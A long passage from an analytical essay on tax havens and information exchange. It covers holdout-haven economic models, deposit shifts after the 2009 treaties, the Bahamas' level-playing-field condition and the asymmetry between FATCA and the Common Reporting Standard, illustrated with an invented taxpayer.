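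Even the deal for 0.12 is poor value. Total business falls from 0.80 to 0.50, so the country pays three quarters of the price of a full agreement for three eighths of the effect. The holdout's profit rises from 0.04 to 0.25, which gives it a good reason to encourage the others to sign.

The level-playing-field condition can thus be a sincere safeguard that also makes agreement easier, because no centre can hope to be the last remaining haven. This works only if every important competitor might join. If one of them never will, a centre can use the same wording to refuse indefinitely without breaking a promise, so the wording of a commitment letter does not show whether the centre is sincere or stalling.

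A centre's response to a substitute for full participation is better evidence of whether its fear of losing customers is sincere. A sincere centre should be willing to sign if the others that can join do so and large countries either compensate it or penalise the holdout, whereas one that is stalling will find a reason to reject those terms too. The Bahamian record is mixed. The demand for penalties on uncooperative OECD members suggests a real concern about competition, but the long wait after the agreement with the United States could have been stalling.

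### When customers lose confidence

Konrad and Stolper (2016), in *Coordination and the fight against tax havens*, explain why a haven might give up its secrecy while its business is still profitable. They mostly consider a single haven. Investors first decide whether to hide their money there. The haven then decides, possibly several years later, whether to keep its secrecy or open its records. Foreign pressure harms a haven that stays secretive, for example through sanctions or a damaged reputation.

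Clara Holm, the invented dentist, owes 16,000 euros a year in tax on her deposit. Hiding the deposit would cost her 4,000 euros in fees, but if the haven later opened its records, she would pay 40,000 in back tax and penalties. The risk is worth taking only if she thinks secrecy has at least a two-in-three chance of lasting.

The chance that a haven resists pressure depends on its investors. If they all expect it to resist, they bring their money, and the fees make resistance worthwhile. If they all expect it to give in, they stay away, and it has no business left to protect. Over a wide range of pressure, either outcome is possible, depending on what investors believe.

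Konrad and Stolper settle the matter by assuming that investors have slightly different information about how much the pressure costs the haven. An investor who is indifferent between coming and staying away cannot tell how many others will come, so she treats every share from none to all as equally likely. If the pressure costs the haven a third of what it would earn with all investors present, at least a third of them must come to cover that cost, and she puts the chance of that at two in three. If the pressure costs any more, she stays away, others reason as she does, and the haven opens its records, even though it would still have made a profit if all the investors had come.

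In general, the haven keeps its secrecy as long as the fixed cost of pressure, measured per potential customer, is no more than

(s − c)(t − s) / (d − s),

where s is the fee, t is the tax avoided, d is the investor's cost if the haven opens its records, and c is any cost of pressure that grows with the amount of money hidden. In Holm's case, with c at zero, this comes to 1,333 euros, a third of the fee. Heavier penalties make the haven weaker. If exposure cost her 64,000 euros, the haven could bear only a fifth of the fee. Higher taxes make it stronger, because evasion saves more. If her tax were 20,000 euros and exposure cost 44,000, it could bear two fifths.

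The formula also qualifies Elsayyad and Konrad's result. In their model, the last haven charges customers all the tax they avoid, but nobody would pay that if there were any risk of exposure. With Holm's original figures, the haven can withstand the most pressure, about 2,000 euros per customer, when it charges a fee of about 9,000 euros. At a fee of 15,000 it can withstand only 600, because she would save just 1,000 euros a year by evading. Losing rivals probably makes a surviving haven better able to resist pressure, but only up to a point.

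Rivals also matter because exposure costs Holm less if she can move her money to a second haven before the first one opens its records. If the cost falls from 40,000 to 24,000 euros, the first haven can bear three fifths of its fee instead of one third. This gives large countries another reason to press all havens at the same time. But Konrad and Stolper point out that moving often comes too late, because the old bank still has the records of earlier years.

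### Complying together, early or late

In *Tax Havens Compliance with International Standards*, Pieretti, Pulina and Zanaj (2019) model two identical havens that each choose when to comply. Waiting postpones the expense of new laws and staff but increases the damage from blacklists and bad publicity. A haven that complies loses tax evaders but can still attract companies that do real business there, so the two havens continue to compete.

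Whether the havens comply at the same time depends on how compliance changes the market. Compliance reduces the amount of foreign capital a haven can attract. It also makes the remaining capital less sensitive to tax, because a company with a real office is harder to move than a deposit. If sensitivity falls proportionally more than the amount of capital, the haven that complies can raise its tax rate. Some capital then moves to its rival, which earns more than before and has a reason to delay, so the havens comply at different dates. The rival's gain resembles the benefit to the last haven in the models above.

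If the loss of capital is proportionally larger, the haven that complies has to cut its tax rate to compete. Its rival then earns less from staying secretive, so it gives up less by complying too. In one invented example, the first haven to comply loses 27 in revenue (from 44 to 17), and the second loses 24 (from 38 to 14). Within a range of dates, each haven does best to comply exactly when the other does.

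Two havens that watch each other may follow an unwritten level-playing-field condition, with both complying on the same date. That date can fall anywhere within a range, so both may comply early or both may comply late. Pieretti and colleagues calculate that high-tax countries lose least when both havens comply at the earliest possible date. They also find that compliance by one haven alone can be no better for those countries than compliance by neither.

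Their historical examples are less convincing than the theory. They date Hong Kong's compliance to November 2005 and Singapore's to February 2009, and call this staggered compliance. But these are the dates when the governments endorsed the OECD standard, and Hong Kong had not yet changed its law to match. They also treat Belgium, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg and Switzerland, which all accepted the standard in March 2009, as a case of simultaneous compliance. But these havens could have been responding to the same threat that month rather than matching each other's dates.

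### Where the deposits went after 2009

In August 2009 France and Switzerland agreed to exchange bank information on request. In the following months someone secretly recorded one of France's richest people and a wealth manager discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. The manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had promised information to France. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) tells this story and then examines whether other depositors moved their money to such places.

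Havens signed hundreds of treaties after large economies threatened them with sanctions in April 2009. The Bank for International Settlements, which collects figures from banks around the world, gave the two economists confidential data on how much residents of each country held on deposit in each of 13 havens, for every quarter from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. The economists could compare, for example, how French deposits in Switzerland changed after the two countries signed a treaty with how deposits changed from countries that had signed none. Their method accounts for fixed differences between pairs of countries and for worldwide events such as the financial crisis. The main comparison covers 1,285 pairs.

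A treaty reduced the partner country's deposits in the haven by about 11 per cent on average, and by about 17 per cent once more than nine months had passed since signature. Johannesen and Zucman estimate that tax evaders own roughly half of all deposits in havens, since companies hold much of the rest for other reasons. If so, the average fall of 11 per cent means that evaders withdrew about 22 per cent of their money.

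The treaties probably caused the fall. Before they signed, the pairs with treaties had not been losing deposits faster than the others. Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, were unaffected by the treaties.

Most of the money that left seems to have gone to other havens. Each further treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2 per cent in every haven with which it had no treaty, and by 1.8 per cent in those that also stayed outside the European savings directive. Deposits did not rise in havens that already had a treaty with that country.

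Johannesen and Zucman do not give a total for the money that moved, but their estimates allow a rough calculation. If French residents hold 100 million dollars in havens, including 10 million in one that signs a treaty with France, about 1.4 million leaves that haven and about 1.1 million turns up in the others. The margin of error is wide, but the result is consistent with total deposits in the 18 havens that report to the Bank for International Settlements, which stayed at about 2.7 trillion dollars from 2007 to 2011.

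Individual havens did much better or worse than that. Jersey's banks lost roughly 100 billion dollars in deposits, equal to 4 per cent of all haven deposits, while Hong Kong's gained about 65 billion. Deposits grew by 60 per cent in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard, and fell by 15 per cent in Guernsey, which signed nineteen.

Depositors could also have left their money where it was and started to declare it. Johannesen and Zucman could check this for Switzerland, because the savings directive produced figures on how much interest EU residents chose to report to their home countries. The share reported rose over time but stayed around 10 to 20 per cent, and it rose no faster for countries that had signed a treaty. The OECD counted almost 14 billion euros in extra tax from offshore account holders between 2009 and 2011. Johannesen and Zucman estimate that this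 corresponds to about 350 billion dollars in newly declared assets, out of roughly 6 trillion in all havens.

The data record a Swiss account in the name of a Panamanian shell company as Panamanian, whoever owns the company. Almost a quarter of all deposits in havens are recorded as belonging to havens. These deposits also fell when the haven that held them signed treaties with high-tax countries. Under plausible assumptions, the people behind the shell companies reacted much more strongly to the treaties than people who held accounts in their own names.

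The small centres were therefore right that some customers would leave for rivals that had signed nothing. But they lost less than they had warned they would. Most of the money stayed, probably because few account holders expected anyone to request information about them.

Johannesen and Zucman conclude that their results support Elsayyad and Konrad's case for one agreement with all havens. The results do support the claim that customers move to the remaining havens, but they cannot confirm that those havens charged higher fees or became harder to persuade, because the data cover deposits and not prices. In 2011 many havens still lacked treaties with any given country, so none was close to a monopoly.

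### What the models leave out

In Elsayyad and Konrad's model, a haven that complies gets only its payment, but a good reputation can also be worth money. Johannesen and Zucman suggest that giving up secrecy may help a centre attract other business, such as investment funds. A centre that expected this would need less compensation and might even want to go first. Pieretti and colleagues include reputation only as a cost that grows while a haven delays.

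The models also keep the number of havens fixed. If only one of the four centres in the illustration remained, earning 0.25, a newcomer could enter and earn 0.11. *The Market for Tax Havens* (Laffitte, 2024) traced the legal reforms of 48 havens and found that rising demand for offshore services made very small countries more likely to become havens. It also found that existing havens responded to new competition by updating their laws, often with the same legal devices as their neighbours. A deal with every existing haven may therefore not last unless it also deters new ones.

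Elsayyad and Konrad treat the high-tax countries as a single buyer and explicitly set aside the problem of getting them to act together. That problem was serious in the OECD because two members, Switzerland and Luxembourg, sold secrecy themselves.

The haven model represents a centre's size only by its number of loyal customers and does not include how much the centre depends on finance. In the model, two centres with the same profits would both accept 10 million euros, even if one were an island that depends on banking and the other a country with many other industries. The island's government might want much more, because it would also have to find new work for its people.

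The largest omission is coercion. Elsayyad and Konrad acknowledge that the cost of a penalty to the country imposing it need not equal the harm to the haven. A large economy can seriously hurt a small island at little cost to itself, and a threat that succeeds may cost it almost nothing. Penalties against a major trading partner are expensive and may bring retaliation. Governments that rely on threats will therefore tend to close the weakest havens first. The centre they cannot press will be among the last open, when secrecy earns the most.

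## How the condition came to be treated as met in 2009

Until 2008 large countries seemed unable to put pressure on Switzerland, but two investigations and a financial crisis changed that. In 2008, according to Jackson, the German authorities investigated 600 to 700 citizens who had reportedly hidden money in Liechtenstein. The American tax authority pursued UBS, Switzerland's biggest bank, which agreed to pay 780 million dollars and admitted that it had advised American clients on hiding assets. The authority also demanded the names of 52,000 account holders. Governments short of revenue in the recession had another reason to look for it abroad.

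Luxembourg was under the same pressure. An American diplomatic cable published by the Luxembourg magazine forum.lu (2015) describes private talks between the US ambassador and Luc Frieden, the minister for justice, the treasury and the budget. The embassy thought the UBS case and complaints from "powerful European Union neighbors" had worried the country's policymakers. A bill in Congress against tax haven abuse had added to their anxiety.

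### Seven holdouts give way

Before the G20 leaders' meeting in London on 2 April 2009, some G20 governments asked the OECD's staff for information on "non cooperative jurisdictions" and received it on 5 March. In a letter of 13 March (OECD, 2009), the OECD's secretary-general, Angel Gurría, assured Frieden that no OECD member met the 1998 tests for a tax haven, but warned that governments were using the data amid "hardening attitudes and mounting pressures to act". He also stressed that the OECD was asking for little, since exchanging information on request needed only "limited exceptions" to bank secrecy.

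Andorra, Liechtenstein and Belgium gave way on banking secrecy on 12 March 2009, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Austria to keep banking secrecy* (2009). DW's *Fighting Tax Fraud* (2009) reported that Liechtenstein promised to adopt the OECD standard and to open talks with Germany the next day. Belgium had already agreed to give the United States bank information and now offered other countries the same. Switzerland, Luxembourg and Austria followed on 13 March. Monaco had given only "indications" by the middle of the month, according to an OECD statement in the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Tax Cooperation* (2009), but by 2 April the OECD counted it as committed too.

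The Swiss change was the most important. The Swiss government's *Switzerland to adopt OECD standard on administrative assistance in fiscal matters* (2009) announced that the country would accept the information-exchange article of the OECD's model tax treaty and renegotiate its own treaties to match. Once a country had a revised treaty with Switzerland, its tax office could ask about an account in Zurich in cases of ordinary tax evasion as well as fraud.

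Hans-Rudolf Merz, Switzerland's president and finance minister, said the country had accepted the rules because being blacklisted, with the sanctions that might follow, would have hurt its economy, according to TradeArabia's *Tax havens agree to crack open the vault* (2009). France and Germany had been pushing to add Switzerland to the OECD's list of uncooperative havens. Merz could not say whether money would now leave the country, but noted that Singapore and Hong Kong had recently adopted the same rules.

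Austria briefly set a level-playing-field condition of its own. In a report by the news agency AFP on 13 March, a finance ministry spokesman said Austria would change its rules only if all countries did the same, and that trusts in the Channel Islands and the laws of Delaware, Montana and Nevada also needed examining. That same day, although nothing had changed in Delaware, Austria agreed to exchange information case by case.

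### The London list

The G20 leaders declared on 2 April that they stood ready "to deploy sanctions". Most of their options repeated measures the OECD had proposed in 2000, but they also wanted development banks to review their investment policies. None of the options specified a tax rate or a starting date.

The OECD (2009) progress report that came out of the summit covered 82 jurisdictions, of which 40 had substantially implemented the standard, 38 had only committed to it and 4 had not committed. A jurisdiction generally needed twelve signed agreements that met the standard to count as having substantially implemented it. The four that had not committed were Costa Rica, Malaysia, the Philippines and Uruguay, and the OECD announced that all of them did so within days. In May the OECD removed Andorra, Liechtenstein and Monaco from its list of uncooperative havens, which left that list empty.

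The middle group included 30 places that the OECD still labelled "tax havens". Sixteen of them had no qualifying agreement, and most of those had made their commitments in 2002. Switzerland, Luxembourg and Austria had none either, but the OECD put them under a separate heading, "Other Financial Centres".

### What the Bahamas said, and what it had asked for

The Bahamian government agreed on 25 March to start negotiating, twelve days after the Swiss announcement and eight days before the London list. Prime Minister Hubert Ingraham reaffirmed the 2002 commitment and told parliament he was satisfied that "much progress has been made" towards the level playing field.

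Ingraham had also been prime minister when the Bahamas made that commitment. The Bahamas Financial Services Board reported at the time that he said the country would not accept heavier obligations than "all other competitor jurisdictions, including OECD-member countries". In 2009 he referred to standards accepted by all OECD members and by "the majority of financial centres". The change from "all" to "the majority" made the condition much easier to meet.

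| Condition in 2002 | Position in late March 2009 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| All OECD members assume equivalent obligations | All 30 accepted exchange on request, but Switzerland, Luxembourg and Austria had no agreement that met the standard | Promised |
| Competing non-members do the same | Singapore and Hong Kong intended to change their laws; Uruguay and three others had promised nothing | Partly promised |
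| Everyone keeps to the same timetable | The Bahamas' own dates, 2004 and 2006, had passed | Lapsed |
| Uncooperative OECD members face the same defensive measures as havens | No member had ever faced co-ordinated measures | Never applied |
| The OECD does not list the Bahamas as uncooperative | It had not done so | Met |
| The Bahamas has a full seat in the Global Forum | It took part and belonged to the sub-group on the level playing field | Met |
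| Exchange on savings in civil cases waits for an international standard | A United Nations committee had endorsed exchange on request in 2008, but Luxembourg still did not report savings accounts automatically | Arguable |
| Parliament approves any new law | The main act was still to come | Open |

The main clause was therefore met only in the weaker sense that Allen gave it in 2002. The former holdouts had "assumed" obligations but had hardly begun the implementation that Warren had wanted. Even Allen's version covered competing non-members, and nobody had decided whether Uruguay was one.

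The Bahamas was now starting at the same time as Switzerland, so Ingraham might have argued that his country's delay had kept the timetable equal, but he did not. He also did not mention the clause on defensive measures. The OECD could no longer satisfy that clause by punishing Switzerland or Luxembourg, because both had just agreed to co-operate.

The OECD did not declare the playing field level. In the OECD's *Tax Co-operation 2009*, published for its September 2009 meeting, the Global Forum called that goal "closer" and said the true test was whether countries implemented the standards effectively.

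### The signing dates

The Bahamas signed a tax information exchange agreement (TIEA) with the United States on 25 January 2002, seven weeks before the OECD accepted the country's commitment letter. It signed no other TIEA until 18 September 2009, according to The Bahamas Investor's *Ten Bahamas TIEAs in force* (2011). Samoa, a Pacific financial centre that also committed in 2002, signed no TIEA before September 2009, according to the list kept by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade.

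| Period | TIEAs signed by the Bahamas | TIEAs signed by Samoa |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2009 | 1 | 0 |
| March to August 2009 | 0 | 0 |
| September to December 2009 | 9 | 12 |
| January to March 2010 | 10 | 0 |
| April 2010 to February 2011 | 4 | 1 |

Samoa seems to have been aiming for the threshold of twelve agreements. It reached exactly twelve on 16 December 2009, when it signed eight in one day. It then signed none for eight months, and only five more by May 2015. It did not sign with New Zealand, one of its most important neighbours, until August 2010.

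The Bahamas passed twelve tax information exchange agreements (TIEAs) on 10 March 2010, three weeks before the G20's deadline, by signing with seven Nordic partners at once. Greenland and the Faroe Islands each counted separately from Denmark. Nick Parmee (2010), in *Bahamas Signs TIEAs With Nordic Nations*, called this the "seven for the price of one" deal and described a "stampede" of offshore centres towards it.

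Unlike Samoa, the Bahamas kept signing agreements after it reached the threshold. By February 2011 it had 24, including ones with Germany, Canada, Japan and India, although it had finished negotiating many of them before it reached the threshold. Its first two new partners had been Monaco and San Marino, small centres that were also short of agreements. Those two agreements were still not in force in February 2011, when French and Mexican tax offices could already send requests to Nassau. The Bahamian parliament had passed the enabling act on 1 July 2010, according to the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Global Forum Confirms The Bahamas’ Commitment to International Standards Not in Doubt* (2011).

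Work on some agreements began before the crisis. The Cook Islands' financial secretary, Sholan Ivaiti (2009), in *Financial Secretary Speech on signing of TIEA*, dated the start of talks with New Zealand to 2004. The two governments signed the agreement on 9 July 2009, along with another on how to divide certain taxing rights. A year later the Cook Islands had 11 agreements. The G20's pressure could have hastened the first signature, but it did not start those talks.

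### Switzerland asks for equal treatment

On 23 June 2009 Merz told a meeting of finance ministers in Berlin that all states and market participants deserved equal treatment, or "a level playing field". According to the Swiss government's *President Merz reiterates Swiss position at meeting of finance ministers* (2009), he meant that all financial centres should apply the same norms, reviewers should check them in the same way, and every country on the OECD and G20 lists should get the same terms. He also objected to excluding OECD members such as Switzerland from drawing up such lists.

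Switzerland had been the main reason the Bahamas wanted such a guarantee. It now had the same complaint that the islands had in 2000, that other governments had judged it by a list it had no part in writing. The Swiss government protested to the OECD that nobody had notified it, although Gurría wrote to Frieden that he had told ambassadors in early March about the material for the G20.

Merz also attacked the threshold. The Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Swiss President Calls for Equal Responsibility for International Cooperation in Tax Matters* reports his argument that an "arbitrary number of agreements" was no measure of the quality of the information exchanged. Gurría replied that twelve was a good indicator but should not become a "numbers game". Merz had a point, since an agreement with San Marino counted as much as one with Germany. He wanted independent reviews of what countries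 did in practice, and in September the Global Forum agreed to hold them. The Bahamas won a seat on the group in charge of the reviews.

But unlike the Bahamas in 2002, Merz did not make Switzerland's duties depend on what others did. He promised to carry out the March decision quickly and pointed to six treaties Switzerland had already renegotiated. Switzerland reached twelve, the same threshold the Bahamas had to meet, on 24 September, a few days after the Bahamas signed its second agreement. In return, Switzerland had obtained "numerous advantages for business", including zero tax rates on some cross-border payments, according to the Swiss government's *Switzerland removed from OECD ‘grey list’* (2009). By contrast, a commentary in The Bahamas Investor found little benefit in most of the Bahamian agreements beyond getting off the grey list (the middle group), because information would probably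 flow only one way.

### Parity or pressure

The Bahamian government said its condition was largely satisfied because the large holdouts had changed their positions. The order of events fits this explanation, since the Bahamas had declined for seven years to go beyond its agreement with the United States, then changed its policy within two weeks of the Swiss, Austrian and Luxembourg announcements.

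The Cayman Islands' commitment of 2000 apparently had no level-playing-field condition. If the condition had been the main obstacle elsewhere, the Cayman Islands should have signed agreements much earlier than their rivals. Yet in 2006 they had only one, with the United States. They signed seven more on 1 April 2009, the day before the London summit. The G20's threat can explain this rush, but since the Cayman Islands had no such condition, it cannot explain the rush or the earlier delay.

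Some centres that had made their commitments conditional also signed agreements before the condition was met. The Isle of Man signed with Australia on 29 January 2009 and with Germany on 2 March, while Switzerland and Luxembourg were still refusing. Guernsey and Jersey each signed with Britain before 13 March.

*The Hypocritical Hegemon* (Lukas Hakelberg, 2020) argues that threats work because a haven needs access to large markets even more than it needs secrecy, since its customers' money mostly comes from those markets. A great power can force a haven to comply by threatening to restrict that access, at almost no cost to itself and without having to buy out the last haven. Hakelberg's main evidence is the later American campaign for automatic reporting, which threatened banks with a specific tax on their American income. The G20's threat of 2009 was much vaguer, but Merz's explanation suggests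 that it was enough to change Switzerland's position.

In July 2010, after the deadline, Vanuatu and Panama had only two agreements each and Nauru had none. The G20 had threatened all three and their rivals had committed, so neither factor explains why they lagged behind other havens. They may have lacked officials or willing partners, or doubted that anyone would punish them.

The two explanations also overlap, because the large holdouts' change of policy both removed the small centres' best excuse and made threats against them more believable. Once Luxembourg had accepted the standard, for example, the OECD could penalise Panama without sparing one of its own members for the same fault.

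Pressure seems to have been the main cause. The Bahamas accepted promises from most competitors instead of equal obligations for all, and timed its signatures to a deadline that others had set. The Swiss reversal probably made it easier for Ingraham to give way, and it let him say that his own terms had been met. Without it, he would have had to abandon the condition openly or risk sanctions.

Bahamian cabinet papers from the winter of 2008–09 could test this reading, since they might show whether ministers discussed their competitors' promises or the cost of sanctions. Records of earlier requests would also help. If Canada or France asked for an agreement in 2007 and the Bahamas refused because of Switzerland, then the condition affected its decisions. If nobody asked, the lack of new agreements before 2009 is weak evidence either way.

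The clearest test would be a centre that was under pressure or had seen its rivals commit, but not both. The Isle of Man came close in early 2009, when it signed under growing pressure although large rivals had not yet committed. But it also had close ties to Britain, and the Netherlands had earlier offered it economic benefits in return for an agreement. No centre in 2009 had seen all its rivals commit while facing no threats itself, because the promises and the threats came in the same few weeks.

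## How the United States receives account data and returns little

The standard that Switzerland, Luxembourg and the Bahamas accepted in 2009 covered only exchange on request. The US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010 went much further. It requires foreign financial institutions to report accounts held by US taxpayers every year, whether or not anyone suspects the holder. Other countries then built a similar system among themselves. The United States did not join it, and sends its FATCA partners much less account data than it receives from them.

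### How FATCA reaches a foreign bank

As Noked (2019) explains in *Should the United States Adopt CRS?*, FATCA requires a foreign institution to register with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and check its records for US persons, including those who control certain companies and trusts that hold accounts. Every year it must then report who they are, how much they hold and what they earn. US persons include citizens who live abroad, so a bank in Nassau has to report an American who moved there thirty years ago.

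An institution that refuses to comply with FATCA loses 30 per cent of certain payments from the United States, because the payer must withhold that share. Suppose a Bahamian investment fund earns 10 million dollars a year in interest on the bonds of American companies. The United States does not ordinarily tax foreigners on such interest, but a fund that ignores FATCA would lose 3 million dollars of it a year unless it gave up most American investments.

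The law conflicted with many countries' secrecy or privacy laws, which forbade banks to send customers' details to a foreign government. From about 2014 the US Treasury dealt with this through two models of intergovernmental agreement. Most countries chose Model 1, under which banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the data to the IRS. Under Model 2, set out in *FATCA Model 2 Agreement No TIEA or DTC* (2014), banks report directly to the IRS, and the two governments fill gaps by exchanging information on request.

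The Treasury's *Model 1A IGA Reciprocal, Preexisting TIEA or DTC* (2014) shows what a partner country gets in return for its help. The United States treats the country's banks as compliant if they and their government meet their obligations, and it withholds nothing from a bank that fails to do so unless the IRS formally classes it as non-participating. Banks also do not have to close the accounts of customers who refuse to co-operate, provided the IRS receives the data. The agreement needs an existing treaty as its legal basis, and a tax information exchange agreement (TIEA) qualifies if it allows automatic exchange. Some of the treaties that small centres had signed to answer individual requests could therefore also be used to exchange data in bulk.

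FATCA also avoids the problem that the last tax haven earns more as its rivals give up secrecy. A bank that stays out pays the 30 per cent withholding tax whatever its competitors do. Participating banks had to report their payments to non-participating banks for 2015 and 2016, and some must withhold the tax when they pass on American income. A banking group may keep a branch in a country that blocks reporting, but that branch must not solicit American customers from elsewhere. A small centre could hardly ask for a level playing field, since its banks would have paid the tax while it waited.

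### What the IRS sends in return

Some partner countries receive no account data automatically. The Treasury wrote reciprocal and non-reciprocal versions of Model 1, and the non-reciprocal version does not require the United States to send account data. Schreiber writes in the *Journal of Accountancy* that the reciprocal version was meant only for countries that have a suitable treaty with the United States and can keep the data confidential. American officials decide case by case which countries qualify.

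Even the reciprocal version requires more of the partner than of the United States. The partner must send the balance of each American's account, the interest and dividends paid into it, whatever their source, and the proceeds when the customer sells securities. If a foreign company or trust controlled by a US person holds the account, the partner must also name that person. For a trust, this can be the person who set it up, a trustee or a beneficiary.

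The United States sends the customer's name, address and taxpayer number, the account number and the name of the bank. It also sends figures for interest on deposits, dividends from American companies, and other American income that US law already requires banks to report. It does not send balances or sale proceeds, and it does not identify the people behind companies and trusts.

The agreement also excludes some accounts entirely. The IRS reports a deposit only if an individual holds it and it earns more than 10 dollars of interest in the year. That threshold is low, since at 4 per cent interest a deposit of just over 250 dollars passes it. The restriction to individuals matters far more, because a depositor can avoid the report by forming a company to hold the deposit. An investment account is reported only if it receives reportable American income, so one that holds only foreign bonds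 is not reported.

The Treasury acknowledged that the exchange was unequal. In the signed agreement with India, which Tax Management India reproduces, the United States promises to pursue regulations and support legislation to achieve "equivalent levels of reciprocal automatic information exchange". The reciprocal model contains the same aim. But this promise only requires the United States to try, much as the Bahamas promised in 2002 only to enter into "negotiations". The Treasury can keep it by asking Congress for a law, even if Congress always refuses. India, by contrast, cannot stop sending data without exposing its banks to withholding.

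### The Common Reporting Standard

Other governments wanted the same information about their own taxpayers. In 2014 the OECD, with the G20's support, produced the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) for the automatic exchange of financial account data. The drafters modelled it on FATCA's Model 1 and kept most of the definitions and checks. The United States promised in its agreement with India to work with the OECD on a common model of this kind.

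A bank in a CRS country identifies customers who are tax residents of other participating countries and reports them to its own tax authority, which sends the data to those countries. The reports cover balances, income from any source and sale proceeds. More than 100 jurisdictions have joined. According to *Rethinking the United States’s Approach to Fighting Tax Evasion*, a commentary in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, the United States is the only G20 country that has not.

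Each participating jurisdiction has promised to exchange data with every jurisdiction that wants its data and can keep them safe. It therefore cannot pick only convenient partners, as some centres did in 2009.

| | What partners send to the US under FATCA | What the US sends under a reciprocal agreement | What CRS countries send each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose accounts | US citizens and residents | Residents of the partner country | Tax residents of partner countries |
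| Account balance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Interest on deposits | Yes | Only if an individual holds the account | Yes |
| Dividends | From any country | From American companies only | From any country |
| Proceeds of sales | Yes | No | Yes |
| People behind passive companies and trusts | If they are US persons | No | If they live in a partner country |
| Penalty for staying out | 30 per cent of certain American payments | None | None in the standard itself |

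The CRS has no withholding tax, so it deals with countries that stay out partly by looking through certain investment entities. When a company or trust opens an account, the bank first classifies it. If it mainly collects investment income, it is normally "passive", and the bank must report the people who control it. But if a professional firm manages its portfolio, it usually counts as a financial institution. If that institution is in a CRS country, the bank does not have to report the people who control it, because the institution must report its own investors.

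That reasoning fails if the entity is in a country that has not joined, because nobody there would send the report. The CRS therefore requires banks to treat a professionally managed investment entity in a non-participating country as passive and identify the people who control it. If a managed trust in South Dakota opens an account in Luxembourg, for example, the bank there must find out who set up the trust and who benefits from it. The rule binds only banks in participating countries, so it does not apply if the same trust keeps its money with a bank in South Dakota.

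### One portfolio held in four ways

Clara Holm, the invented dentist who owes 40 per cent tax at home, now has a million euros in a mixed portfolio. She keeps 400,000 euros on deposit and earns 16,000 in interest. Her American shares, worth 300,000, pay 6,000 in dividends, and her Australian bonds, also worth 300,000, pay 12,000 in interest. She also sells some of the shares during the year for 50,000 euros. Her country takes part in the CRS, receives data from the Bahamas and has a reciprocal FATCA agreement with the United States. The table shows what her tax office receives without a request.

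| How she holds the portfolio | Balance | Deposit interest | American dividends | Australian interest | Sale proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own name, Bahamian bank | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Own name, American bank | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| American company, American bank | No | No | No | No | No |
| American company, Bahamian bank | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the dentist holds the Bahamian account in her own name, her tax office can see all 34,000 euros of income, on which she owes 13,600 euros in tax. It can also see the million and ask where it came from.

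The American bank's report covers 22,000 euros of the income. If Holm declares only that part, she saves 4,800 euros in tax on the Australian interest. If she moved the whole portfolio into Australian bonds, the reports would stop. Still, the report is very useful to her tax office, because the IRS supplies her name, bank and account number, which is enough to ask the United States for the rest.

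In the third case Holm forms a Delaware corporation, which opens the account. The deposit no longer belongs to an individual, and the investments now belong to an American company rather than a resident of her country, so the IRS has nothing to send. Her tax office could still request information, but it has no reason to suspect that the company exists. The corporation may owe American tax, so this route makes most sense for someone who wants to hide where the million came from. If Holm chose a form of company that American tax law disregards, the bank might have to report the company's income under her name.

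The last case shows how much depends on the bank's location. If the corporation holds the same portfolio at a bank in Nassau, the bank must report Holm as the person in control, either under the ordinary rule for passive companies or, if a professional manager runs the portfolio, under the look-through rule. The Bahamas, which spent years on the OECD's lists, now gives her tax office information that the office cannot get from Delaware.

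### Why the United States has stayed out

The Treasury cannot legally close most of the gap by itself. It can exchange what American banks already report, but US law does not generally make them report the balances of foreign customers or the foreigners who control a company. Noked writes that Congress would have to order banks to make the necessary checks, whether the United States joined the CRS or made its FATCA agreements fully reciprocal.

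Noked complained in 2019 that the government had done nothing to keep its promise of equivalence. The Treasury's later budget proposals for fiscal years 2023 and 2024 would have required American institutions to report the account balances of non-US customers, according to Deloitte (2023). IHS Markit reported that the Treasury also wanted information on the foreign owners of passive entities, which it could share automatically with partner countries. Congress enacted neither proposal. The Treasury sends so little because it lacks the authority to send more, but that does not explain why Congress has not granted the authority.

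American banks had fought a much smaller step, a 2012 Treasury rule that required them to report deposit interest paid to individuals in countries with which the United States exchanges tax information. The bankers' associations of Florida and Texas sued, partly because they expected foreign depositors to move their money elsewhere. A federal court upheld the rule in 2014, and an appeals court ordered the case dismissed a year later. Senator Rand Paul repeatedly introduced bills to repeal FATCA, which would also have ended the flow of account data to the United States.

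The bankers argued, as the Bahamas had in 2002, that their customers could leave for a competitor that reported nothing. But by 2018 the main competitors had started to report under the CRS, so a depositor who left Miami to avoid disclosure had fewer places to go than one who left Nassau in 2002.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has made the fullest official case against the CRS. In April 2019 it considered whether the United States should replace FATCA with the CRS, and did not recommend the change. It objected partly because the IRS would stop receiving account data on Americans living abroad, since the CRS works by tax residence and not by citizenship. A French bank would report the account of an American living in Paris only to France.

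Noked's answer to this is convincing. The CRS lets each country define its own tax residents, and if a person is resident in two countries, both receive the report. The US government already regards all its citizens as US tax residents, and the OECD has confirmed that such a definition fits the standard. If the law is unclear, Congress could clarify it in the act that adopts the CRS. Foreign banks would have to keep asking about citizenship, as they already do for FATCA.

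The GAO also said that adopting the CRS would impose an unknown cost on American banks. The cost is real, but many of these banks already comply with the CRS in their foreign branches and subsidiaries, so the government could have collected figures. Foreign banks, meanwhile, pay to comply with both FATCA and the CRS, which overlap. The GAO accepted that only full American adoption of the CRS would remove that burden. *Rethinking the United States's Approach to Fighting Tax Evasion* goes further and proposes a single system, in which the United States would join the CRS and a withholding penalty like FATCA's would be added to it.

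The GAO's remaining objection is that joining the CRS would bring the IRS no additional information on US accounts, because FATCA already delivers it. This is harder to answer from a purely American point of view. Noked replies that the GAO ignored the tax that other countries lose, and that the United States has an interest in keeping foreign evaders out of its banks. The first point concerns fairness, which Congress can disregard with few consequences. Countries usually agree to give information in order to receive it, but the threat of 30 per cent withholding has already got the United States the information it wants, so its partners have little left to offer.

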